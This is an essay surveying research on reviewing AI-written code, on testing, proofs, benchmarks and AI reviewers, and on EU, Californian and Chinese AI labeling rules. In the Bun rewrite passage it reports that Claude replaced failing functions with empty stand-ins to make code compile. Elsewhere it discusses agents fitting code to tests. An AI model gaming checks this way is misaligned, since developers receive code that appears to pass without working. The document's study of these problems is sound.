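In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that 447 Microsoft engineers penalized code labeled as AI-assisted. In October and November 2025, each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Three of the pieces had planted bugs. Each of the four came with a fictional author, either a junior "Level 1" engineer or a senior "Principal" one, and a commit message ending with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". The researchers randomized which author and which sentence went with each piece.

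The AI sentence changed the author's competence rating by −0.07 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The change in the experiment by Acar and colleagues was −0.31. On the scale that Butler and colleagues used for their main analysis, a penalty that large would have been about −0.28, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to +0.06. The data therefore rule out a penalty of that size, but not one a little under half as large. The AI sentence also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, willingness to recommend the author for a job, or the number of comments that reviewers left.

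The author's seniority did affect reviews. The same engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior author, and they considered that author less competent. Senior reviewers did this about as much as junior ones. Many review tools show job titles by default, so a company worried that AI labels make reviews unfair has at least as much reason to worry about titles. Butler and colleagues suggest reconsidering which facts about an author a review tool should show.

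The experiment has some weaknesses. Butler and colleagues did not preregister the analysis, and they did not ask participants whether they had noticed the AI sentence. Some clearly had, since 28 of 238 reviews with written feedback mentioned AI when the message disclosed it, compared with 7 of 236 when the message denied it. If many other reviewers overlooked the sentence, the experiment would underestimate any penalty.

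The study also doesn't settle whether disclosure makes reviewers more careful. The researchers counted comments but did not score whether reviewers found the planted bugs. Some participants left no comments even on buggy code, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one. People may not try as hard when reviewing code that will never run.

### Why the experiments disagree

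| Study | Reviewers | What the label said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | A machine wrote the change | Slightly fewer acceptances |
| Tang and colleagues | 28 participants, mostly students | Copilot wrote the code | More bugs fixed |
| Schilke and Reimann | Over 5,000 people | A person used AI for a task | Less trust in the person |
| Acar and colleagues | 1,026 engineers | An engineer used AI | Lower opinion of the engineer, but not of the code |
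| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers | AI assisted the author | No detected effect |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 participants | A human or an AI proposed the revision | No supported effect |

Reviewers' own experience with AI probably explains much of the difference between the two large experiments on competence. Only 41% of engineers at the company in the earlier research had used its AI coding tool, while 97.8% of the Microsoft participants used AI to write code at least occasionally. If non-users lowered their ratings by 0.90 points and users did not lower theirs, a group with 2.2% non-users would show an average penalty of about 0.02 points on an 11-point scale, far too small for either experiment to detect.

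This doesn't prove that using AI makes people fairer, because the engineers who had adopted the tool may already have thought well of AI. If so, a company that forced everybody to use AI could still have many reviewers who look down on colleagues for using it. Another reason for caution is that Schilke and Reimann found that some penalty remains even among people who like technology.

The labels were also worded differently. Huang's students believed that a machine had worked alone, while the Microsoft engineers read about a human author who had used AI as an assistant and was still responsible for the result. The engineers' indifference may not extend to pull requests that an autonomous agent opens, where it can be unclear who will answer questions.

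The Microsoft experiment also compared disclosure of AI use with an explicit denial. In practice, contributors who did not use AI usually say nothing about it, and so do many who did. The experiment therefore cannot show whether reviewers treat an admission of AI use differently from silence. Since each engineer saw both the disclosure and the denial, some may also have guessed what the researchers were studying and taken care not to seem biased.

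### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe much stronger reactions when researchers ask them directly. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human-authored ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. The survey also asked what respondents would do if part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time. For a human-authored change, 19.4% would block approval until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9% for an AI-authored change. The share who would approve the change and document the uncertainty was 19.8% for human-authored changes and 5.5% for AI-authored ones.

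Respondents also wanted different evidence before approving AI-authored changes. For human-authored changes, the most common reason to feel ready to approve was that tests covered the risky behavior (41.0%). For AI-authored changes, only 23.8% chose this, while 55.2% wanted to be able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. Even so, more respondents would run or inspect the tests when checking difficult logic in an AI-authored change (65.0%) than in a human-authored one (52.1%). Some explained that AI-written tests can be shallow, so the tests need checking as well.

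However, reviewers reported using about three methods on average to check difficult logic, whether the author was an AI or a person. For AI-authored changes, they more often reported rewriting part of the logic to verify it (20.5%, compared with 11.1% for human-authored changes) and less often reported asking for clarification (50.0%, compared with 70.9%). The lower rate of clarification requests is awkward for disclosure rules meant to prompt discussion of the code. Reviewers may see less point in asking someone to explain code they did not write.

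The survey doesn't show whether these answers reflect prejudice or good judgment. Respondents were thinking of the AI-authored changes they usually see, which may be worse or harder to check, rather than comparing identical code. Among those who found AI-authored changes harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 26.6% mentioned large or numerous changes. It is sensible to block a large change that nobody can verify, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

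The survey also casts some doubt on the idea that familiarity removes the penalty. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-authored pull requests reported only a slightly smaller gap in trust. But reviewing other people's AI-written code may be a less pleasant way to become familiar with AI than using it to write one's own. The survey also defined AI-authored changes as those written mostly by an AI system, whereas the Microsoft engineers read about AI assistance.

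The researchers found nearly 3,900 developers' email addresses and advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Asking about human and AI authors side by side may also encourage people to report a difference, although they could say there was none.

Few respondents seem to reject code automatically because AI wrote it. A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reports that reviewers were willing to spend time on an AI-authored change if it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project and evidence beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted a contributor who would answer questions and maintain the code later.

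### What happens in repositories

Records from GitHub seem to show much less caution. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, AI tools alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing only 16%.

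The comparison with human work suggests that people don't skip reviewing code because AI wrote it. In projects for which the researchers had both kinds of pull request, 71.1% of the agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65.5% of the human ones. People took part in almost the same share of each, 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for humans. In the remaining projects, about 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. The low overall review rate for agents therefore has more to do with which projects use them than with how reviewers respond to AI authorship. Some of the remaining projects may be the work of one person who directs an agent and merges whatever looks right.

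Pull requests by agents and humans differed more in how they were reviewed than in how often. Among reviewed pull requests, people did all the reviewing for 25% of those written by humans and 8% of those written by agents. About 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human work. A person's comment is therefore weaker evidence that somebody evaluated the code when an agent wrote it.

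These records have large gaps because they count a review only if the reviewer left a comment. They miss a maintainer who reads every line and approves without commenting, but include one who glances at the code and writes "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. They removed pull requests with signs of AI authorship from the human group, but that group still includes people who used AI and left no trace. The study therefore compares work that agents openly submitted with work that showed no signs of AI authorship.

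Other records suggest that AI-written code gets more discussion once a person starts reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful, or that the code needed more fixing. The analysis comes from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which also found that the adoption rate for code suggestions was 39.9 percentage points higher when they came from human reviewers than when they came from AI reviewers. A pull request reviewed only by AI tools may therefore have had less useful scrutiny than its number of reviews suggests.

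Merge rates are no better as a measure of fairness. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) analyzed 9,799 agent pull requests that people had reviewed. They hypothesized at the outset that acceptance and rejection do not reliably reflect an agent's ability without the review discussion. Acceptance and rejection are also unreliable evidence of bias, because a project may close an agent's pull request for being wrong, unwanted or a duplicate, and nobody can observe how it would have treated the same patch under a human name.

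A project could run an experiment to test whether disclosing AI use changes how people review code. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment on code review with anonymous authors, and a similar one should work for AI disclosure. Contributors would disclose AI use as usual, but the review tool would hide the disclosure from a random half of reviewers until they had given a first verdict. The project could then compare how many bugs each group missed and how many sound patches each group rejected. It would still have the disclosures on record for tracing faults later.

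## Can tests, proofs and review judge code without asking who wrote it?

An automated test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A patch passes or fails regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it. Most other checks that software projects use don't depend on authorship either, but human review can, because a label saying who or what wrote the code can change the reviewer's attitude.

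The patch described earlier stops a program from crashing when a user types a date in the wrong format. Maintainers would usually run tests on it first because tests need almost no human time. One test might enter "31/02/2026" and confirm that the program asks for another date. If it passes, the maintainers know that the patch handles this input, but they can't be sure about any other.

Static analysis examines code without running it. Compilers do some of this, and so do tools that search for known kinds of mistakes, such as using a value that may be missing. An analyzer can sometimes rule out a mistake for every possible input, which tests rarely can. But in 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for all other programs, whether they have a given property of behavior. Every analyzer therefore misses some faults, raises some false alarms or sometimes gives no answer. An analyzer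 also can't determine whether a program's users mean March 4 or April 3 when they type 03/04.

A human or AI reviewer can ask whether the patch does the right thing. It might avoid the crash by silently replacing every bad date with today's, which would pass a test that checks only for crashes. Reviewers can also judge whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the program, but they disagree with each other and overlook things.

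Finally, the project can release the new version to a few users and watch for failures before giving it to everyone. Real users type dates that nobody on the project would have thought of. But they suffer from any fault they find. Some faults also produce no complaints, and a security hole, for example, may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

### What 100 passing tests prove

Suppose the date patch has a fault that shows on 1% of inputs, and the tests use inputs picked at random. Each test has a 99% chance of missing the fault, so the chance that 100 tests all miss it is 0.99^100, or 37%. It takes 299 tests to bring that chance below 5%. In general, a 95% chance of finding a fault that shows on a share *p* of inputs requires about 3/*p* tests, so a fault on one input in 10,000 requires about 30,000. Good testers need far fewer tests because they choose awkward inputs, such as February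 29 or an empty line.

The 37% figure also depends on nobody having adjusted the code to fit the tests. Coding agents often run a project's tests and revise their code until it passes. Suppose every version an agent writes has a different fault of this size. Each version has a 37% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of the first five passes is about 90%. At the extreme, a program that stores the 100 expected answers will pass every test and may be wrong on every other input. People can fit code to tests too, but an agent produces new versions much faster.

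A project can restore the original odds by keeping some tests private or generating new ones after the patch arrives. A faulty version would then have a 63% chance of failing at least one of 100 new tests. Random dates are easy to generate, but someone has to decide what the program should do with each one.

Tests catch many of an agent's mistakes. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) traces the development of a 21,000-line tool that Claude wrote entirely, including its 1,467 tests. In 14.3% of the times Claude generated code, the code had a real error that the tests caught before Claude committed it to the project. Nobody knows how many errors the tests missed. When one model writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

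### Machine-checked proof

A proof covers every input, not just the sample that tests run. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, including statements about programs. A small component called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules and accepts or rejects the proof. Nobody has to trust the proof's source, which can be a mathematician, a model or blind trial and error.

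Checking proofs by computer matters more as models write longer ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form that a computer can check. Few people could check a proof that long by reading it.

Someone must still check that the formal theorem matches the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so anyone who forgets to write "positive" has stated something false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. That mistake is fairly harmless because the kernel will reject every attempted proof. Stating too little is worse because Lean can accept the proof. For example, if a theorem about a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a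 program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The theorem should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A proof can also rest on an unproved assumption that its author added, so a careful reader will use Lean's command for listing assumptions.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a favorable case because its statement fits on one line and its proof is very long. A full statement of which inputs count as dates for the date patch, and what the user should see in each case, could easily be longer than the patch.

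Even a correct proof of the right theorem may not belong in a project. The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, review contributions although Lean has already checked the proofs. They consider whether a definition is general enough for later work, whether the library already has the result under another name, and whether others will be able to find the proof and repair it when something changes. They could apply all these standards without knowing who wrote the proof, but applying them takes an experienced person.

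### Passing the tests and deserving to be merged

Ordinary software rarely comes with a proof, so most of the evidence on AI-written code comes from tests. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for coding models, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, with tests that people screened for fairness. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used SWE-ABS, a set of stronger tests for the same problems. By their count, 18.6% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,682 of 14,446) failed the stronger ones, and they call these patches "plausible but wrong".

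The share of patches that are actually wrong is probably lower, because tests can also reject correct patches. When Shen and colleagues rechecked a sample of 90 patches, they judged eight of the "wrong" ones to be correct. Seven had failed because they didn't match a detail of the official fix that wasn't in the problem description, such as the name of a helper function, and the eighth had failed because the test itself was broken. The researchers also found three "correct" patches that mishandled an input the tests didn't cover.

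OpenAI had given up on the benchmark by then. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), the company said in February that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions, and that models had seen some of the problems in training. Shen and colleagues also found signs that a model had seen problems in training. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the description of each problem and asked for the official fix. For 38 of 67 problems, it reproduced every changed line that wasn't already in the description.

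Better tests would still leave out much of what maintainers care about. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, created the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, the criteria cover correctness, style, the quality of the patch's own tests and whether the patch sticks to the task. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the other criteria add up to a weighted score.

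In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 42.8%. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 49.1%. Many of the new criteria in *FrontierCode 2.0* concern thoroughness. If the task describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough patch fixes both. A test written only from the bug report would pass a patch that fixes only the reported bug.

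A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the patches met the blocking criteria, since no patch can score more than 100%. The true share may be a good deal higher, so the score is not the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge. FrontierCode also has no score for human contributors. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding subtle faults in the merged code, including a security vulnerability in one change. Some human patches that maintainers accepted might therefore also score badly on FrontierCode.

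### What the tests did for Bun

Against these results stands a case in which tests supported a huge AI-written change. Bun is a program for running JavaScript. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes translating its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The change added more than a million lines, far too many for anyone to review line by line. (Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.)

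The project could rely so heavily on tests because they already existed and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. They are in TypeScript and check what the program does, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. The agents also used the failing tests as a list of things to fix, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

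Sumner did not skip or delete any tests, and made sure they were running before merging the change. This precaution was sensible because Claude had earlier replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins when Sumner asked for code that would compile. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

Bun moved to Rust for its static analysis. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after the program had released it, or from releasing it twice. The Rust compiler rejects such code, except in sections that programmers mark as "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the new version.

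Sumner merged the rewrite once every test passed on all six platforms. It still introduced 19 known faults that the old version did not have, all of which the team has since fixed. One arose because the compiler kept a line of code in the developers' version but dropped it from the users' version, so tests of the developers' version could not catch it. In another, Claude had left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

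To find such faults, the team released the rewrite as a preview before making it the official version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to it in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than any official release.

The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Users had spent much longer with the old version and may not have found all the new faults, so the net reduction may not be 109 bugs.

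Few AI-written patches can rely on tests as heavily as Bun's rewrite did. The rewrite was a translation that should behave like the original, so the old tests already defined most of what the new code should do. For a new feature, somebody has to work out what correct behavior is and write the tests. That situation is more common, and FrontierCode's scores are a better guide to it.

### Is AI-written code more faulty?

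The best-known early study is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub's Copilot write 1,689 programs for tasks where security mistakes are likely. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable. The study did not compare them with programs written by people, and the model is now five years old.

In 2025 the security company Veracode gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models and found a security flaw in 45% of the results. Veracode also chose tasks in which a known mistake was possible and didn't compare the results with human code, so neither figure shows that AI code is less secure than human code.

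Comparisons with human code are more useful but give mixed results. In December 2025, CodeRabbit reported 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated pull requests as in human ones. If the AI-generated pull requests were also 1.7 times as long, the number of issues per line would be the same. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects reverted commits by two of three AI tools less often than human commits.

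Much of the research data is also old. Leith notes that AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents, ends on August 1, 2025, before large improvements in the models. One comparison of defects and vulnerabilities relies mainly on code from the ChatGPT-3.5 era. There is therefore no good estimate of how today's best models compare with human programmers on the same work.

Surveys can't fill this gap. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 99.1% said they had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most experienced developers have probably done the same with a colleague's code. More usefully, developers who read AI code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs.

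### Who does the checking?

The main objection to judging code by its properties is that many projects lack the time to read it carefully. The developers who built FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task. No maintainer can spend that long deciding whether to merge a stranger's patch. In the study by Latif and colleagues, developers said that checking AI-generated code used up much of the time they had saved by generating it.

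Projects can have the submitter do some of the work. Kornia, for example, asks for test logs, which a maintainer can check. An explanation is less useful if the contributor's AI tool wrote it. Leith checked Claude's statements during development against the code and found at least one factual error in roughly one of every four or five responses. Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, but only 79.4% of the time when it proposed a design fix.

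Limits on patch size also help, because reviewers accept more faulty code when the code is complex. But under a strict limit, a contributor who finds the same bug in six places may have to fix only one or split the work into several patches, each of which needs a review.

AI reviewers cost very little. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models each review the same 90 patches to Django, a tool for building websites. All the patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the stronger tests and the researchers' corrections showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the project's code and run their own tests. The table gives the results at the highest of three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering.

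| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 2 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 3 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 | 4 | $0.01 |

Suppose a project receives 1,000 patches that pass its tests, of which 167 are wrong, roughly the share the stronger tests find for Django. For about $120, Opus would reject 91 of the wrong patches and accept the other 76. It would also reject about 48 good ones. Of the patches it accepted, 91% would be correct, compared with 83% without a reviewer. This is a real improvement for the price, but about a third of the rejections would be mistakes, so a project that automatically closed every rejected patch would lose good work.

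The reviewers may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that examined the failing test judged that the original problem did not require the tested behavior, so some of the patches counted as wrongly accepted may have been fine. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI review to block merges, so they had little reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

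A second review by the same AI model with the same instructions may add little. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again, it gave the same verdict every time. If two reviewers each accepted 45% of wrong patches independently, only 20% would get past both. Sumner used two AI reviewers for each change to Bun, showed them only the changed code and told them to assume it was wrong. They caught many bugs, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice. Sumner doesn't report how many bugs they missed or how often they objected to sound code, though reviewers told to find fault will probably object to sound code more often.

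## What must be disclosed by law, and what is exempt?

A reader can't test a news photograph the way a maintainer can test a software patch. For images, recordings and published text, lawmakers have relied more on rules about origin. The most detailed of these, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, gives some duties to providers (the companies that supply AI systems) and others to deployers (the companies and professionals that use them).

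| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of chatbots, agents and other interactive systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate or alter media or text | Mark the output and offer a way to detect the mark | Standard editing and insubstantial changes |
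| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that infer emotions or sort people by their bodily features | Tell the people exposed to the system | Some police uses |
| 50(4) | Deployers who make deepfakes or publish text on matters of public interest | Label the content | Text that somebody has reviewed and answers for |

These duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until December 2 to start marking outputs, but the other duties had no grace period. Nobody has to label material published before August. However, an article that AI wrote in July needed a label if a company published it unreviewed in September.

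Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a startup with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain whom and what Article 50 covers. The Commission published them on July 20, 13 days before the duties applied. The EU's Court of Justice may interpret the law differently. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out practical steps for marking and labeling.

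### Who doesn't have to label

The labeling duty does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. Suppose a hobbyist makes the fake speech described earlier, in which a politician withdraws from an election, and earns nothing from it. The company that supplied the video generator must mark the file, but the hobbyist doesn't have to label it. Neither does the social media platform, because a company that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer. A very large platform may still have to act under the Digital Services Act.

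An advertising agency that made the same video would have to label it. There is a practical case for this difference, since regulators could hardly supervise millions of private users. But it means the labeling duty doesn't cover many of the political fakes that people worry about most.

### What escapes marking

Source code needs no mark, even if it includes comments in ordinary language. The Commission reasons that marks exist to help people recognize AI content, so output that people aren't meant to interpret or act on doesn't need them. An agent could write the entire date patch, and EU law would not require a mark on it.

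The agent may still have to identify itself. Under the guidelines, agents must disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act whenever they are reasonably likely to deal with a person. A code assistant sold only to professional developers is exempt because its users know it is AI, but a maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger's agent may not know that an agent sent it. If the agent then answers the maintainer's questions, Article 50(1) would seem to require it to say that it is an agent and name the person it acts for. This is close to what accountability rules in open source require, although naming someone doesn't guarantee that they understand the patch.

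Short outputs such as single words, image captions and interface labels are also exempt from marking. So are technical documents that stay within a company, if the company has safeguards to keep them there.

The broadest exemption covers standard editing and other changes that largely preserve the original's meaning, style and intent. Grammar correction, noise reduction and face blurring qualify, but summaries and substantial rewriting do not. A provider must therefore consider what the AI changed as well as whether AI was involved, so the rule depends partly on the artifact's properties.

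Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. Changing the color of someone's skin requires a mark, but colorizing a black-and-white photograph does not, even though the model has to guess everyone's skin color. AI translations of text are also exempt. There is a good reason to treat them differently from generated essays, since a translation should preserve the author's meaning, but a model can reverse that meaning by dropping the word "not". Providers can mark more than the law requires, as with Claude's watermark in translations.

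The exemption for translation doesn't cover imitating a voice. If an AI tool dubs a politician's real speech into another language using a copy of the politician's voice, the provider must mark the result.

### What counts as a deepfake

For images, audio and video, the labeling duty covers only deepfakes, which must resemble something existing and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic portrait of a person who never existed can be a deepfake. A court might reject this broad reading, even though such a portrait can deceive people.

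Whether content appears authentic depends on its audience. Publishers must consider everyone who is reasonably likely to see it, including children and people who know little about AI. Whether the publisher meant to deceive anyone doesn't matter. In a car advertisement, an AI-generated picture that makes the car look better than it is needs a label, but a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape usually doesn't.

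The disclosure duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Under the Code, filmmakers can disclose deepfakes in the credits, and galleries can do so in a leaflet. If a work is partly informative, as a documentary may be, the ordinary labeling rules apply.

### An edited news photograph

Suppose a newspaper photographs a demonstration outside a town hall and edits the photograph before publishing it. The table shows how the guidelines apply to five possible edits.

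| Edit | Must the tool's provider mark it? | Must the newspaper label it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI brightens the picture and reduces noise | No | No |
| AI blurs a child's face | No | No |
| AI removes a passerby from the background | Probably not | Probably not |
| AI removes a group of counter-demonstrators | Yes | Yes |
| An editor crops out the counter-demonstrators by hand | No | No |

Readers could get the same false impression from either of the last two pictures, but Article 50 covers only the one that AI altered. Removing the passerby is harder to classify. The Commission gives removing a passerby as an example of an insignificant edit, but warns that substantial AI editing of the background in a journalistic image can affect whether people see it as authentic. If the passerby was a minister who claimed to be elsewhere that day, the newspaper would have to label the picture.

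The photograph needs a label even if an editor approves it, because the exemption for reviewed work covers only text. It also doesn't qualify for the lighter rules on creative work, since its purpose is to inform.

The marking and labeling tests can produce different results for the same edit. The guidelines list deleting a background as a minor edit that needs no mark, but the same edit to a news photograph could require a label. A toolmaker can't know where a picture will appear, so marking every picture its AI has altered may be simpler.

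### An AI-drafted article

Suppose the same newspaper asks a model for an 800-word article about the council's decision to close a swimming pool. The article concerns a matter of public interest, so it needs a label unless it meets two conditions. First, someone with relevant knowledge must review its substance, or an editor must exercise real control over it, and either process must include checking the facts. Second, a person or company must hold editorial responsibility for it, and the public must be able to find their contact details.

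Correcting the spelling is not enough to qualify for the exemption. The newspaper also loses the exemption if a model makes substantive changes after an editor approves the article. The Commission gives a human-reviewed AI translation as an example of exempt text, which suggests that an unreviewed translation of an article about the council would need a label even though it needs no mark.

The newspaper can therefore either label the article or review it and take responsibility for it. The second option replaces disclosure of provenance with accountability. That is sensible if the purpose is to prevent deception, because readers can hold someone responsible for a false statement whether or not a model wrote it. But it doesn't help readers who want to know about AI use for other reasons, such as deciding whether to pay for a subscription.

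Regulators will also find it hard to check whether the review took place. Under the Code, publishers without existing editorial procedures must adopt a policy, name the responsible person and describe the staff and measures devoted to review, but they don't have to document the review of each article. A regulator who suspects that nobody read an article would need other evidence, such as mistakes that any reviewer should have caught.

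The Code also defines the text that signatories must label more narrowly than the Act does. The Act requires a label on text that lacks either human review or editorial responsibility, while the Code's definition covers only text that lacks both. Taken literally, that definition would leave a website with a named publisher and no human review outside the Code's labeling commitments, although the Act still requires the website to label its articles.

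A reviewed article can lawfully have no label and still contain a watermark, because the provider must mark text regardless of what an editor does later. So a fact-checker who detects the watermark hasn't shown that the newspaper broke the law.

### Two layers and 200 tokens

Under the Code, most AI-made images, audio and video must have two layers of marking: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The drafters concluded that no single technique is good enough. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC argues that only C2PA meets its criteria. Providers may also keep logs or fingerprints of their outputs, but not as a substitute for both layers.

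Text in a PDF or Word file also needs both metadata and a watermark. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Texts shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) don't need a watermark, because current watermarks are too unreliable at that length. A product review or social media post copied from a chatbot will therefore often have no mark. The drafters expect the threshold to fall as watermarking improves.

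The Code sets no maximum error rate. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples, but they can use their own internal tests until regulators recognize common benchmarks. Two companies could therefore fail to detect very different shares of their own output and both consider themselves compliant.

Signatories must also provide a free detector, though they may restrict detection of text watermarks to verified experts such as researchers and fact-checkers. The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027, so that people don't have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories can use a common interface that sends each query to the right detector, a detector that several companies share, or a "signpost" (a publicly readable mark in the content that shows which detector to use), or they can propose an equivalent.

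*Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) mentions partnerships with other AI developers, including Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI, to promote trust across platforms.

### The categories that the drafters dropped

Earlier versions of the Code required more. The labeling part of the first draft, Bechmann, De Gregorio and Botan's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), required publishers to label deepfakes and public-interest text as either "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted." Fully AI-generated content contained no authentic human work. AI-assisted content mixed human and AI work in a way that affected its meaning, accuracy or emotional tone, or could otherwise mislead.

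The second category was very broad. It included removing an object from a photograph, summarizing an article, and using a beauty filter that changed how old someone looked. It even included removing background noise if this made an interviewee seem to be somewhere else. An article that a journalist wrote and a model partly rewrote would have had the same label as one that a model wrote and a journalist partly rewrote. Publishers would also have needed a record of what people and models each did, which many don't keep.

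In March 2026, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explained that they had made voluntary whatever went beyond the Act. Article 50 requires publishers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content, but not to specify which. The final Code accordingly has no duty to sort content. It offers three free icons, one reading "AI generated", one reading "AI modified" and one with only "AI", and publishers may design their own label if it prominently features those two letters. (The Commission tested the icons with users.)

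The drafters made a similar change to the technical rules. The second draft required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video to identify the right detector. In the final Code, such a watermark is only one option for making detectors work together.

The second draft also left key definitions and exemptions to the Commission's guidelines. In *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, aicentral objected that the EU still could not define the central terms of its own rules. The guidelines have since clarified many of them, but they came out almost six weeks after the final Code. Companies that wanted to prepare early had to design their marks before they knew exactly which outputs needed them.

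### California, China, India and South Korea

Other governments have assigned the duties differently. California's AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2, 2026 to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. These providers must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems create, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detector. The law does not cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a violation that lasts a year could cost about $1.8 million.

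From 2027, California will also require large online platforms to show users any origin information that survives in a file, and will forbid them from knowingly stripping it where keeping it is technically feasible. The EU's Code only encourages platforms to preserve marks.

From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices sold in California must let users add a signed record of origin to what they capture, and new devices must add one by default where feasible. This would gradually make a missing record more informative, though people will keep using older phones for years.

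China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect in September 2025 and cover text as well as media. Providers must add hidden marks to files and, for content that could confuse the public, visible labels. Platforms must then tell users how strong the evidence of AI origin is:

- If the file's metadata identifies it as AI-made, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares AI use, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
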